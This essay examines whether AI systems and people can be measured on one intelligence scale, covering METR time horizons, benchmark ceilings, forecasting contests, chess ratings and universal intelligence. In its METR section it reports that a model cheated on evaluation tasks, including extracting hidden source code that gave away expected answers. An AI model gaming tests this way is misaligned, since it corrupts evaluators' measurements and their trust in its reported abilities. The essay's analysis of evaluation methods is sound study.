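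None of these analyses puts people and models on the same scale. Horsepower, acceleration and top speed are correlated among cars, and strength, sprinting and jumping are correlated among athletes, but neither set of correlations gives us a way to measure how athletic a car is. Models probably do have a general factor, contrary to Alfour's claim, but he was right that a human IQ test does not measure it.

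### The argument that "smarter than humans" means nothing

Some writers go further and reject the comparison itself. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend much of the reasoning behind this view. With every step written out, the argument runs:

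1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments.
2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and an agent can be good with some and bad with others.
3. No way of listing and weighting them is uniquely correct.
4. Therefore no single number for overall intelligence is uniquely correct.
5. One agent is smarter than another only if it has a higher number for overall intelligence.
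6. Therefore "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel support the third premise by imagining someone who sorts every task into types, gives each type a weight and calculates that a system's intelligence is 3.56. Someone else could choose different but equally reasonable weights and get a very different answer. They also object to using human strengths as the standard. People see well and learn languages easily, but they cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

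AI's abilities are especially uneven, so researchers often call them "jagged". Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer "strange intelligence", meaning a mixture of superhuman abilities with failures that few people would share. They expect this mixture to last as long as machines and brains work differently. An absurd mistake therefore does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for an optical illusion does not prove that a person lacks it. A high IQ score does not prove that a system has broad abilities either.

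The third premise matters less when abilities are closely correlated. If agents that are good at one thing are good at everything else, almost any weighting will rank them in the same order. A single number therefore loses less information when we compare language models with each other than when we compare a language model with a person.

The fifth premise is the weak one. Consider three invented agents with scores out of ten on four abilities:

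| Ability | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Understanding a contract | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Counting objects in a photograph | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Planning a journey | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Machine B is better than the person at all four abilities. It equals machine A at arithmetic and is better at the other three. It therefore surpasses both however we weight the abilities, as long as no weight is negative and not all the weight is on arithmetic. Mathematicians call this dominance, and ordinal scales are enough to establish it.

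Neither machine A nor the person dominates the other, so the order is only partial. It ranks machine B above both but does not rank machine A against the person. Adding up the columns gives machine A 30 points and the person 25, but if counting objects matters three times as much as each of the other abilities, the person leads by 43 to 40. In this case, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that any overall verdict depends on the weights someone chooses.

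Dominance is hard to achieve on a long list of abilities. If two agents are evenly matched and their abilities are unrelated, the chance that a particular one wins on all four abilities is 1 in 16. On twenty abilities it is about one in a million. Dominance is more likely if the abilities are correlated or one agent has a large general advantage. But machines don't dominate people if people still lead on a single ability, and critics can always look for another such ability to add to the list.

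The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition allows a few exceptions and leaves out domains that nobody cares about, but somebody still has to decide which domains are of interest. "Smarter than humans" has a definite meaning once we specify the abilities, the people being compared with the machine, and how many exceptions we will accept. Without those details, people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AI is smarter than they are.

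### A hard case: easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested AI on tasks that people find easy, such as counting objects in a photograph, reversing a string of letters or following an arrow. The Google researchers kept a question only if at least one model in their trial group had failed it. They then gave one version of each question to four people and kept the question only if at least three answered correctly. After further checks, the exam had 136 families of four closely related questions, or 544 in all.

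On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. By this measure, the same five models averaged 86 per cent, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 per cent.

The stricter measure magnifies small mistakes. The researchers ran every question six times and calculated the chance that four runs picked at random would all be right. If a model made one mistake in six runs of a question, that chance is 5 in 15, or a third. If it made no mistakes on the other three questions in the family, it would have 23 right answers out of 24, or 96 per cent, but a consistency score of only 33 per cent for that family. In the actual results, Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on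 a single try but 29 points behind on consistency.

People were right 91 per cent of the time on the questions that survived the checks, so the best models did better than the average person on a single try. The comparison is rough, because people answered only one question in each family and the researchers had already removed the questions that people found hardest. Before those questions were removed, people were right 80 per cent of the time.

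We don't know how consistent people would be, since nobody answered a question more than once. If their mistakes were random, they would get 16 in a row right only 21 per cent of the time (0.908¹⁶). But the same calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra gives 70 per cent, well below its actual 92 per cent, because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions, and people's mistakes may be too. The exam shows that models can be unreliable at easy tasks, but not that people are more reliable.

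People and models were weakest at different things. People were most accurate on questions about pictures, at 84 per cent, and least accurate on mathematics and following rules, at 76. Models had the opposite pattern, with 83 per cent on pictures and 98 on mathematics. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated, at −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Extra reasoning time also helped models much less with pictures than with mathematics. When the researchers cut the reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematics and by 3 on pictures.

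This is some of the best evidence that people and models do not share a scale. If a test measured one ability in the same way in both, the questions that were hard for people should also be hard for models. However, the researchers looked for questions that models got wrong, which could distort the correlation. The accuracy figures for people and models also come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Still, the result fits the earlier test of Claude 3 Opus, whose successes on matrix puzzles bore no relation to people's.

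Whether the best models surpass people at these tasks depends on which abilities are compared. They do if the only measure is average accuracy on a single try. The answer is less certain if reliability and visual perception are counted separately, and the human figures for reliability are missing. An employer who wants a system to read thousands of delivery notes unsupervised has good reason to consider both reliability and visual perception.

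### Three ways to surpass people

Dominance compares agents' results, regardless of how they achieved them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine might surpass people.

A speed superintelligence does everything that a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a copy of a human mind that runs 10,000 times as fast as a brain and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, four years of work would take about three and a half hours. Speed is measured on a ratio scale, so "10,000 times as fast" has a definite meaning. But such a mind might not solve any problem that a person could not solve with enough time. On an exam with no time limit, it might get the same marks as the person it was copied from.

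A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. Its performance need not grow in proportion to the number of its members. A thousand translators can translate a thousand documents at once, but a thousand mathematicians who all think alike may be little better than one at finding a proof that depends on a single idea. Copies of the same AI model have this problem. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 per cent of questions correctly on one try and 97.9 per cent correctly at least once in four tries, so more copies would have helped with almost none of the questions it got wrong.

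A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing people with chimpanzees. One chimpanzee with unlimited time, or a million working together, would not write a legal contract. Quality superintelligence is what most people mean by "smarter than humans", and it is the form with no natural unit. We could recognise it by dominance, if a machine regularly solved problems that people could not solve however long they took or however many worked together. That would rank the machine above us but would not measure the gap.

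## Measuring machines against human time, human scores and human opponents

Dominance can show that a machine surpasses people but not by how much. Researchers have tried to measure the gap using the hours a person needs for a task, the share of test questions a system gets right, and its results in games against other players.

### How human hours become a score

METR, a research non-profit, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

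METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR times people and tests AI models on the same tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. METR then runs the AI model six times on every task.

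The next step is to fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's formula as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. The size of β shows how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50 per cent chance of success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

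Suppose a model has an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6, with time in minutes. Its horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The formula gives it a 77 per cent chance on a 32-minute task and a 23 per cent chance on a 512-minute task. Someone who needs it to succeed 80 per cent of the time can rely on it only for tasks of up to 26 minutes.

The horizon refers to the time people need for a task, which is typically several times longer than an AI system spends on it. A system with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project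 might need much less time.

### The values of late 2026

In March 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and similar models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 48-fold since March 2025, or about five and a half doublings.

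METR expanded its test to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them took eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). By February the expanded set was "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

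The scoring rules can matter even more than the shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
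| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian explain that METR had no valid human time for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra adds that such estimates are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for the best models. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent.

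The doubling time is more reliable, and changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis. If METR's human times were all double their true values, every horizon would be twice as long too, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady trend follows almost automatically from the choice of a logistic curve, because a new model that solves even one more task will tend to continue the trend. That can't be the whole explanation, because the choice of curve affects how much each additional task adds to the horizon but doesn't make new models solve more tasks.

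### Tasks that no person has finished

METR's method requires a human time for every task. If nobody has finished a task, there are no successful times to average, so somebody has to estimate one. This can work for a large software project, because an engineer who has built smaller programs has some basis for a guess, but it works much less well for a discovery.

The general Jacobian conjecture, which AI disproved in 2026, had been open for 87 years. Those years don't measure how much human working time the problem requires, because mathematicians worked on it on and off, and sometimes several did so at once. Adding up their hours wouldn't measure it either. If a hundred mathematicians had each spent a thousand hours on it and failed, we would know only that 100,000 hours of that kind of work were not enough. Once a machine has published an answer, we can time how long a person takes to check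 it, but checking is a different and much easier task.

Even ordinary long projects raise this problem. METR (2026) asks whether an AI system with a three-year time horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole job independently. It concludes that there is "no right answer", because none of its tasks involve repeated interaction with a person. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while most projects that take months require people to work together.

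Very long horizons can also come from the formula itself. If the invented model with an α of 4.2 had a β of 0.3 instead of 0.6, its horizon would rise from 128 minutes to 11 days. With a β of 0.1, it would be about 8 million years. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a similar result, about 844,000 years, from a re-analysis of METR's data. Its author warned against taking the figure literally and concluded that Claude had basically caught up with the people METR had timed, who had lacked strong incentives to do well. METR itself mentions a good argument that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon. A horizon of thousands of years would therefore probably mean that task length no longer predicted whether the system would fail, not that anyone had found a task that long.

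Researchers can test machines on unsolved problems without knowing how long people would take to solve them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 per cent. Researchers can use these scores to compare machines on work that no person has done, though nobody knows how hard the other 66 problems are.

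### Whether hours measure difficulty

*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, objects to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, even when the times are known. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage. By that measure, Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. But tasks can be hard in different ways, and hours don't show how one kind of difficulty compares with another. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel takes a huge amount of energy, factoring a number with a trillion digits takes computation, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism takes new ideas.

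The essay also warns of a "benchmark bias". A program can mark a task only if somebody can state in advance what counts as success. Developers can then train models on the same criteria, so models tend to be best at the tasks that are easiest to test. The essay compares forecasting transformative AI from such tasks to using Paleolithic canoeing records to predict when people would reach the moon.

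Commenters replied that a measure can predict well without being coherent in theory. As language models grow, they predict text better and also improve at many other tasks, although nobody has derived this link from first principles. METR has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, with very different horizons. The essay's author accepted that a strange measure may turn out to predict something, but thought there was only weak evidence that this one did.

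Shannon and Amundsen are a good reason not to use hours as a general scale of achievement, but they are less of a problem for comparing software tasks, which make up most of METR's test. The warning about benchmark bias has held up better. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

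Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's reports of AI performance on their own internal work. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios can't be used to correct METR's figures, because the companies' tasks differ from METR's and Naam used extrapolations instead of METR's own measurements. But they suggest that a horizon measured on tidy, automatically marked tasks is a poor predictor of how an AI system will perform in an office.

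Even within software, multiplying human time by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI from which of 26 models solved it. Difficulty hardly rose between human times of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily with each doubling outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and there is no particular reason to expect the pattern to continue beyond that.

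### What a test loses near full marks

Many tests have a human baseline, the score people get on the same questions. Suppose experts average 90 per cent on a test of 41 problems. A machine that scores 50 per cent is clearly well behind them. But a machine slightly better than the experts might get 40 or 41 right, and a vastly better machine can't get more than 41.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, rose through almost the whole possible range in 14 months. It was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI noted in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

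| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch (July 2025) | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | Corrected |

Epoch AI has since declared the tier saturated. According to systems-analysis.ru, the corrected version has 43 problems, two of which are public and don't count towards the main score. A score of 97.6 per cent therefore means 40 out of 41 problems solved, and the only higher score is 100 per cent.

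Questions also become less informative as a model approaches full marks. In the kind of statistical model that Nguyen and Fithian use, the information a question gives about a solver's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a right answer. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 1/2 and 0.024 when *p* is 40/41. A test designer would need about ten times as many questions to measure a model with GPT-6 Astra's score as precisely as one that gets half of them right.

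Luck also matters more near the ceiling. A model with a 98 per cent chance on each problem has a 44 per cent chance of getting all 41 right. For a model with a quarter of the error rate, 0.5 per cent instead of 2, that chance is 81 per cent. One run could easily give the two models equal scores or rank them in the wrong order. Even well below the ceiling, the same score can reflect different abilities. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs in which GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each time, but not the same six.

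Mistakes in the answer key can further lower the highest achievable score. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42 per cent of the original FrontierMath problems. Correcting them raised scores but left the order of the models broadly the same. Part of the rise from 38 to 88 per cent may therefore come from these corrections.

### A contest that the world scores

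Events settle forecasting questions, so no answer key is needed. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares professional forecasters with AI bots, and Ben Wilson reports the latest results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, but a year before that round the professionals had led by 20 points.

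Metaculus compares two forecasters by taking the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome and multiplying its natural logarithm by 100. If the professionals give an event an 80 per cent chance, the bots give it 70, and it happens, the professionals gain 100 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.7), or 13 points. If it doesn't happen, they lose 41, because they gave the actual outcome 20 per cent and the bots gave it 30. A lead of 20 points per question means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22 per cent higher than the bots' figure, while a lead of 0.26 points means about a quarter of one per cent higher.

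If the bots pull ahead of the professionals, the same calculation can measure their lead, and the organisers can still compare bots with each other once the professionals stop taking part. The bots may pull ahead soon. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

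Forecasts can only be as accurate as the events are predictable. Nobody can expect to call a fair coin correctly more than 50 per cent of the time. If the bots and the professionals are both close to the best possible forecasts, their scores will stay close however much the bots improve. A tie can't show whether they have reached that limit, so a good forecasting contest needs questions on which more skill would still help.

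### The Y-axis argument

People often judge the pace of AI progress by the slope of a chart. *METR Time Horizons* uses METR's results to suggest that time horizons now grow tenfold a year, though it notes that METR's choice of tasks may explain this rate. In 2026 several writers argued that such slopes have no fixed meaning, because equal steps on the vertical axis of most AI charts need not represent equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, applies this argument both to claims that AI is improving exponentially and to claims that its progress is stalling.

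Suppose a new model comes out every year, and each can answer questions one level harder than the last. Test A has 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10 questions at the five levels. Test B has 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5.

| Year | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 85 |
| 4 | 90 | 95 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

Progress by the same models leaps in the third year on test A but slows every year on test B. The difference comes entirely from where the test designers put most of their questions.

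The FrontierMath scores are just as ambiguous. In percentage points, the step from 13 to 38 per cent is much bigger than the step from 88 to 97.6 per cent, at 25 points compared with under 10. But on the logarithm of the odds of success, which statisticians often use and METR's formula also uses, the earlier step is smaller, at 1.4 compared with 1.7. Both scales put the models in the same order, and the test results don't show on which scale equal steps match equal gains in mathematical ability.

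Time horizons are better in this respect, because an hour of human work means something outside the test. A doubled horizon has a definite meaning in human hours, but Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that it doesn't correspond to a definite gain in ability. Even the hours become doubtful when a model nears the test's ceiling. In April 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest problems, so nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

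Lizka advises treating scores as loose rankings. People can also track individual milestones, such as the first AI system to prove a given theorem, or compare an old model's work with a new one's.

When the size of a difference matters, it is better to measure something with a unit of its own, such as the money an AI system earns or the time it saves people. These measures take longer to collect and depend on many things besides the model, but a saving of two hours is twice a saving of one. Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing a plot of human time against estimated difficulty with every set of horizons, so that readers can see where a longer horizon means little.

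Another proposal is to treat each benchmark as a set of matches between models, in which the higher score wins, and to calculate Elo ratings from the results. The gap between two ratings then has a clear meaning, the chance that one model beats the other, but the ratings ignore the size of each win.

### Chess after the machines won

Chess players have used Elo ratings for decades, and machines overtook the best players long ago. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest official rating of any person, 2,882, in 2014. The strongest chess programs now have ratings of around 3,600 on separate lists for programs.

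The physicist Arpad Elo designed his system so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A player who leads by *d* points has an expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 400 points makes the ratio of expected scores ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies it by ten. With a lead of 800 points, the higher-rated player's expected score *E* is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−2)), or about 99 per cent.

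| Lead in points | Expected score | Points dropped in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 200 | 76% | 24 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 9.1 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 1.0 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.1 |

The same formula applies to the Arena leaderboard. Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points in March 2026, so voters would be expected to prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's 53 per cent of the time.

Since only differences count, Elo ratings have no true zero, and a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400.

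Head-to-head games are a poor way to estimate a very large gap in strength. Suppose an engine wins all 100 games of a match against a grandmaster. Ignoring draws, this would happen 37 per cent of the time if the engine led by 800 rating points, and 90 per cent of the time if it led by 1,200. The result is good evidence that the engine leads by at least 600 points or so, but it sets no upper limit. Telling a lead of 800 from one of 1,200 with any confidence would take several hundred games.

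Rating lists avoid this problem by using a chain of opponents. If A scores 76 per cent against B, and B scores 76 per cent against C, each step is worth 200 points and A leads C by 400, even if A and C never meet. This relies on the odds multiplying along the chain as the formula predicts, and on having players of intermediate strength. The only players between the best person and the best engines are other engines.

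Chess engines and people are now rated in separate pools, with people playing people and testers running thousands of games between engines. Each list predicts results within its own pool. The 718-point gap between Carlsen's 2,882 and an engine's 3,600 is meaningful only if the two lists are linked. The Swedish Chess Computer Association linked its early ratings to human ones through games against people, and in 2000 it lowered every engine's rating by 100 points to improve the match. This did not change the predictions for games between engines.

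Handicap games are a newer way to compare chess engines with people. In 2016 the engine Komodo beat the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura by 2½ to 1½ in games where it gave up a pawn or a similar advantage. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when it played every game without one of its knights.

Suppose an engine playing without a knight scores one out of six against a grandmaster rated 2,500. That score corresponds to a deficit of 280 points, so the engine plays at about 2,220 on the human list. Suppose the same engine, again without a knight, scores evenly against a weaker engine rated 2,100 on the engine list. The human list is then 120 points higher for the same strength of play, so an engine rated 3,600 on the engine list would be about 3,720 on the human list.

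Six games are far too few for a precise link, and a missing knight may matter less against a person, who can still blunder under time pressure, than against another engine, which rarely will. Handicap games probably give a rough estimate of the gap, perhaps to within a few hundred points, which is more than a hundred straight defeats can provide.

The best engines also draw almost every game against each other from the normal starting position, which limits how far apart their ratings can be. If one engine wins 2 games out of 100 and the rest are drawn, it leads by only 7 rating points. Organisers of engine tournaments therefore choose openings that favour one side and let each engine play both colours. If the stronger engine then wins 30 games, loses 10 and draws 60, its lead is 70 points. The measured gap between two engines thus depends partly on the openings they play.

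Human chess ratings still work as designed, even though the highest one no longer marks the limit of known chess. A player rated 2,700 should score 76 per cent against one rated 2,500, exactly as before Deep Blue. Organisers use ratings to pair opponents and award titles, and neither purpose requires people to be the best players in the world.

Chess engines can also compare champions who never shared a pool of opponents, which ratings can't do. An engine can examine their moves and estimate how much each mistake weakened the player's position. In 2006 the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the program Crafty to compare the world champions this way and found that José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the smallest average error.

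### Famous problems and understanding

The aim of a chess game is to win, so an engine that wins more games is better at chess. Mathematics is different, according to 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (11 September 2026), Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they say AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, the goal of mathematics is understanding, and solving such problems is only a proxy for it.

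The proxy worked well among people because a mathematician who proved a famous conjecture had nearly always spent years developing ideas, and could explain them to colleagues and use them on other problems. A machine may produce a proof without any of this. A proof checker can confirm that every line is correct even when no person knows why the theorem is true.

A proof has value of its own, because other results can depend on it and mathematicians can study it afterwards. Some machine proofs may teach people a great deal, but a count of solved problems doesn't distinguish these from proofs that nobody learns anything from. If the signatories are right about the goal, a measure of progress should test what a proof enables mathematicians to explain, teach and use that they could not before. People remain part of that measure however good machines become, because it tests their understanding.

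## Definitions of intelligence that make no reference to people

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without mentioning people, so that one scale could cover a person, a fly and a chess program. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best-known such measure, also called universal intelligence. It formalizes the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted an absolute measure, unlike IQ, which depends on the group tested.

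### Universal intelligence

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number that is higher when the agent does better. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a right guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. Chess, an exam or a job can be described in the same way.

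Success in one environment is not enough to show intelligence. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still play well, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. Legg and Hutter therefore include every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the evidence. IQ tests also rely on this principle. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers followed by 58.

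The simplicity of an environment depends on *K*, the length of the shortest program that produces it, counted in bits (the ones and zeros that make up a program). A trillion zeros in a row have a small *K*, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−*K*). That is 1 in 1,024 for a *K* of 10 and about one in a million for a *K* of 20. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

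Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

where μ is an environment, *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1, and Σ means adding up the results for all computable environments.

Deep Blue gets a low score on Legg and Hutter's measure because it excels in one fairly complicated environment and fails nearly everywhere else. A simple program that records which actions have earned rewards does better, since it can exploit easy patterns wherever they occur. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and always picks the action with the best expected reward, gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might score nearly as well as people, because human brains are specialised for information from human senses.

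Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs stop. But researchers can estimate the scores by sampling. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tested agents in environments generated by random programs. When each bit is chosen at random, a particular 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 tries on average, and shorter programs come up more often. Simple environments therefore appear more often without anyone calculating *K*. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher.

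An agent that acts at random also scores above zero on this scale, because it earns some reward by luck. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the lowest score belongs to an agent that skilfully avoids rewards, which is as hard as earning them. To correct this, *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests giving every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which each reward becomes an equal punishment. The gains and losses of an agent that ignores rewards then cancel out, so it scores exactly zero.

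### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Chess takes many lines of code in most languages, but only one word in a language with a built-in command for chess. To define *K*, Legg and Hutter must therefore choose one of infinitely many reference machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program.

Suppose agent A earns the full reward of 1 in environment 1 and 0 in every other environment, while agent B earns 1 in environment 2 and 0 in every other.

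| Reference machine | *K* of environment 1 | *K* of environment 2 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Second | 5 | 2 | 1/32 | 1/4 |

Although neither agent has changed, A scores eight times as much as B on the first machine and one-eighth as much on the second.

Legg and Hutter accepted that a different machine could change the ranking, but thought the problem was limited. Changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any *K*. That number is the length of a program that translates between the two machines. For many purposes, three extra bits hardly matter when *K* is a million, but they change a weight of 2^(−*K*) by a factor of eight, however large *K* is.

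Eight years later, Hutter and Jan Leike showed how serious the problem is. An environment could reward an agent for ever if its first action is to do nothing, and never otherwise. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight, so every agent that begins by doing nothing scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001. The limit on translation does not exclude such a machine, because it could run all ordinary programs with about ten extra bits each (2^(−10) is roughly a thousandth). Leike and Hutter proved more generally that any computable agent scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine, and they called the measure "entirely subjective".

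One reply is to use only simple, natural machines. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness were somewhat reassured by sensible results from the first machine they tried, but they tried no others. Attempts to define which machines are natural have made little progress. In 2010 Markus Müller looked for machines that others can easily simulate, but his calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes symmetry between reward and punishment as a desirable property, but acknowledges that others are hard to find. Symmetry sets the zero point of the scale but still allows many machines, which can rank agents differently.

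Another option is to drop the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) treats environments as voters, each of which favours the agent that earns more reward there. This ranks agents without giving them scores, and somebody still has to choose which sets of environments count as a majority. The paper also points out that almost all environments have a *K* above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine an agent's universal intelligence. This is a weakness in a measure for superhuman machines, which may differ mainly on complicated problems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

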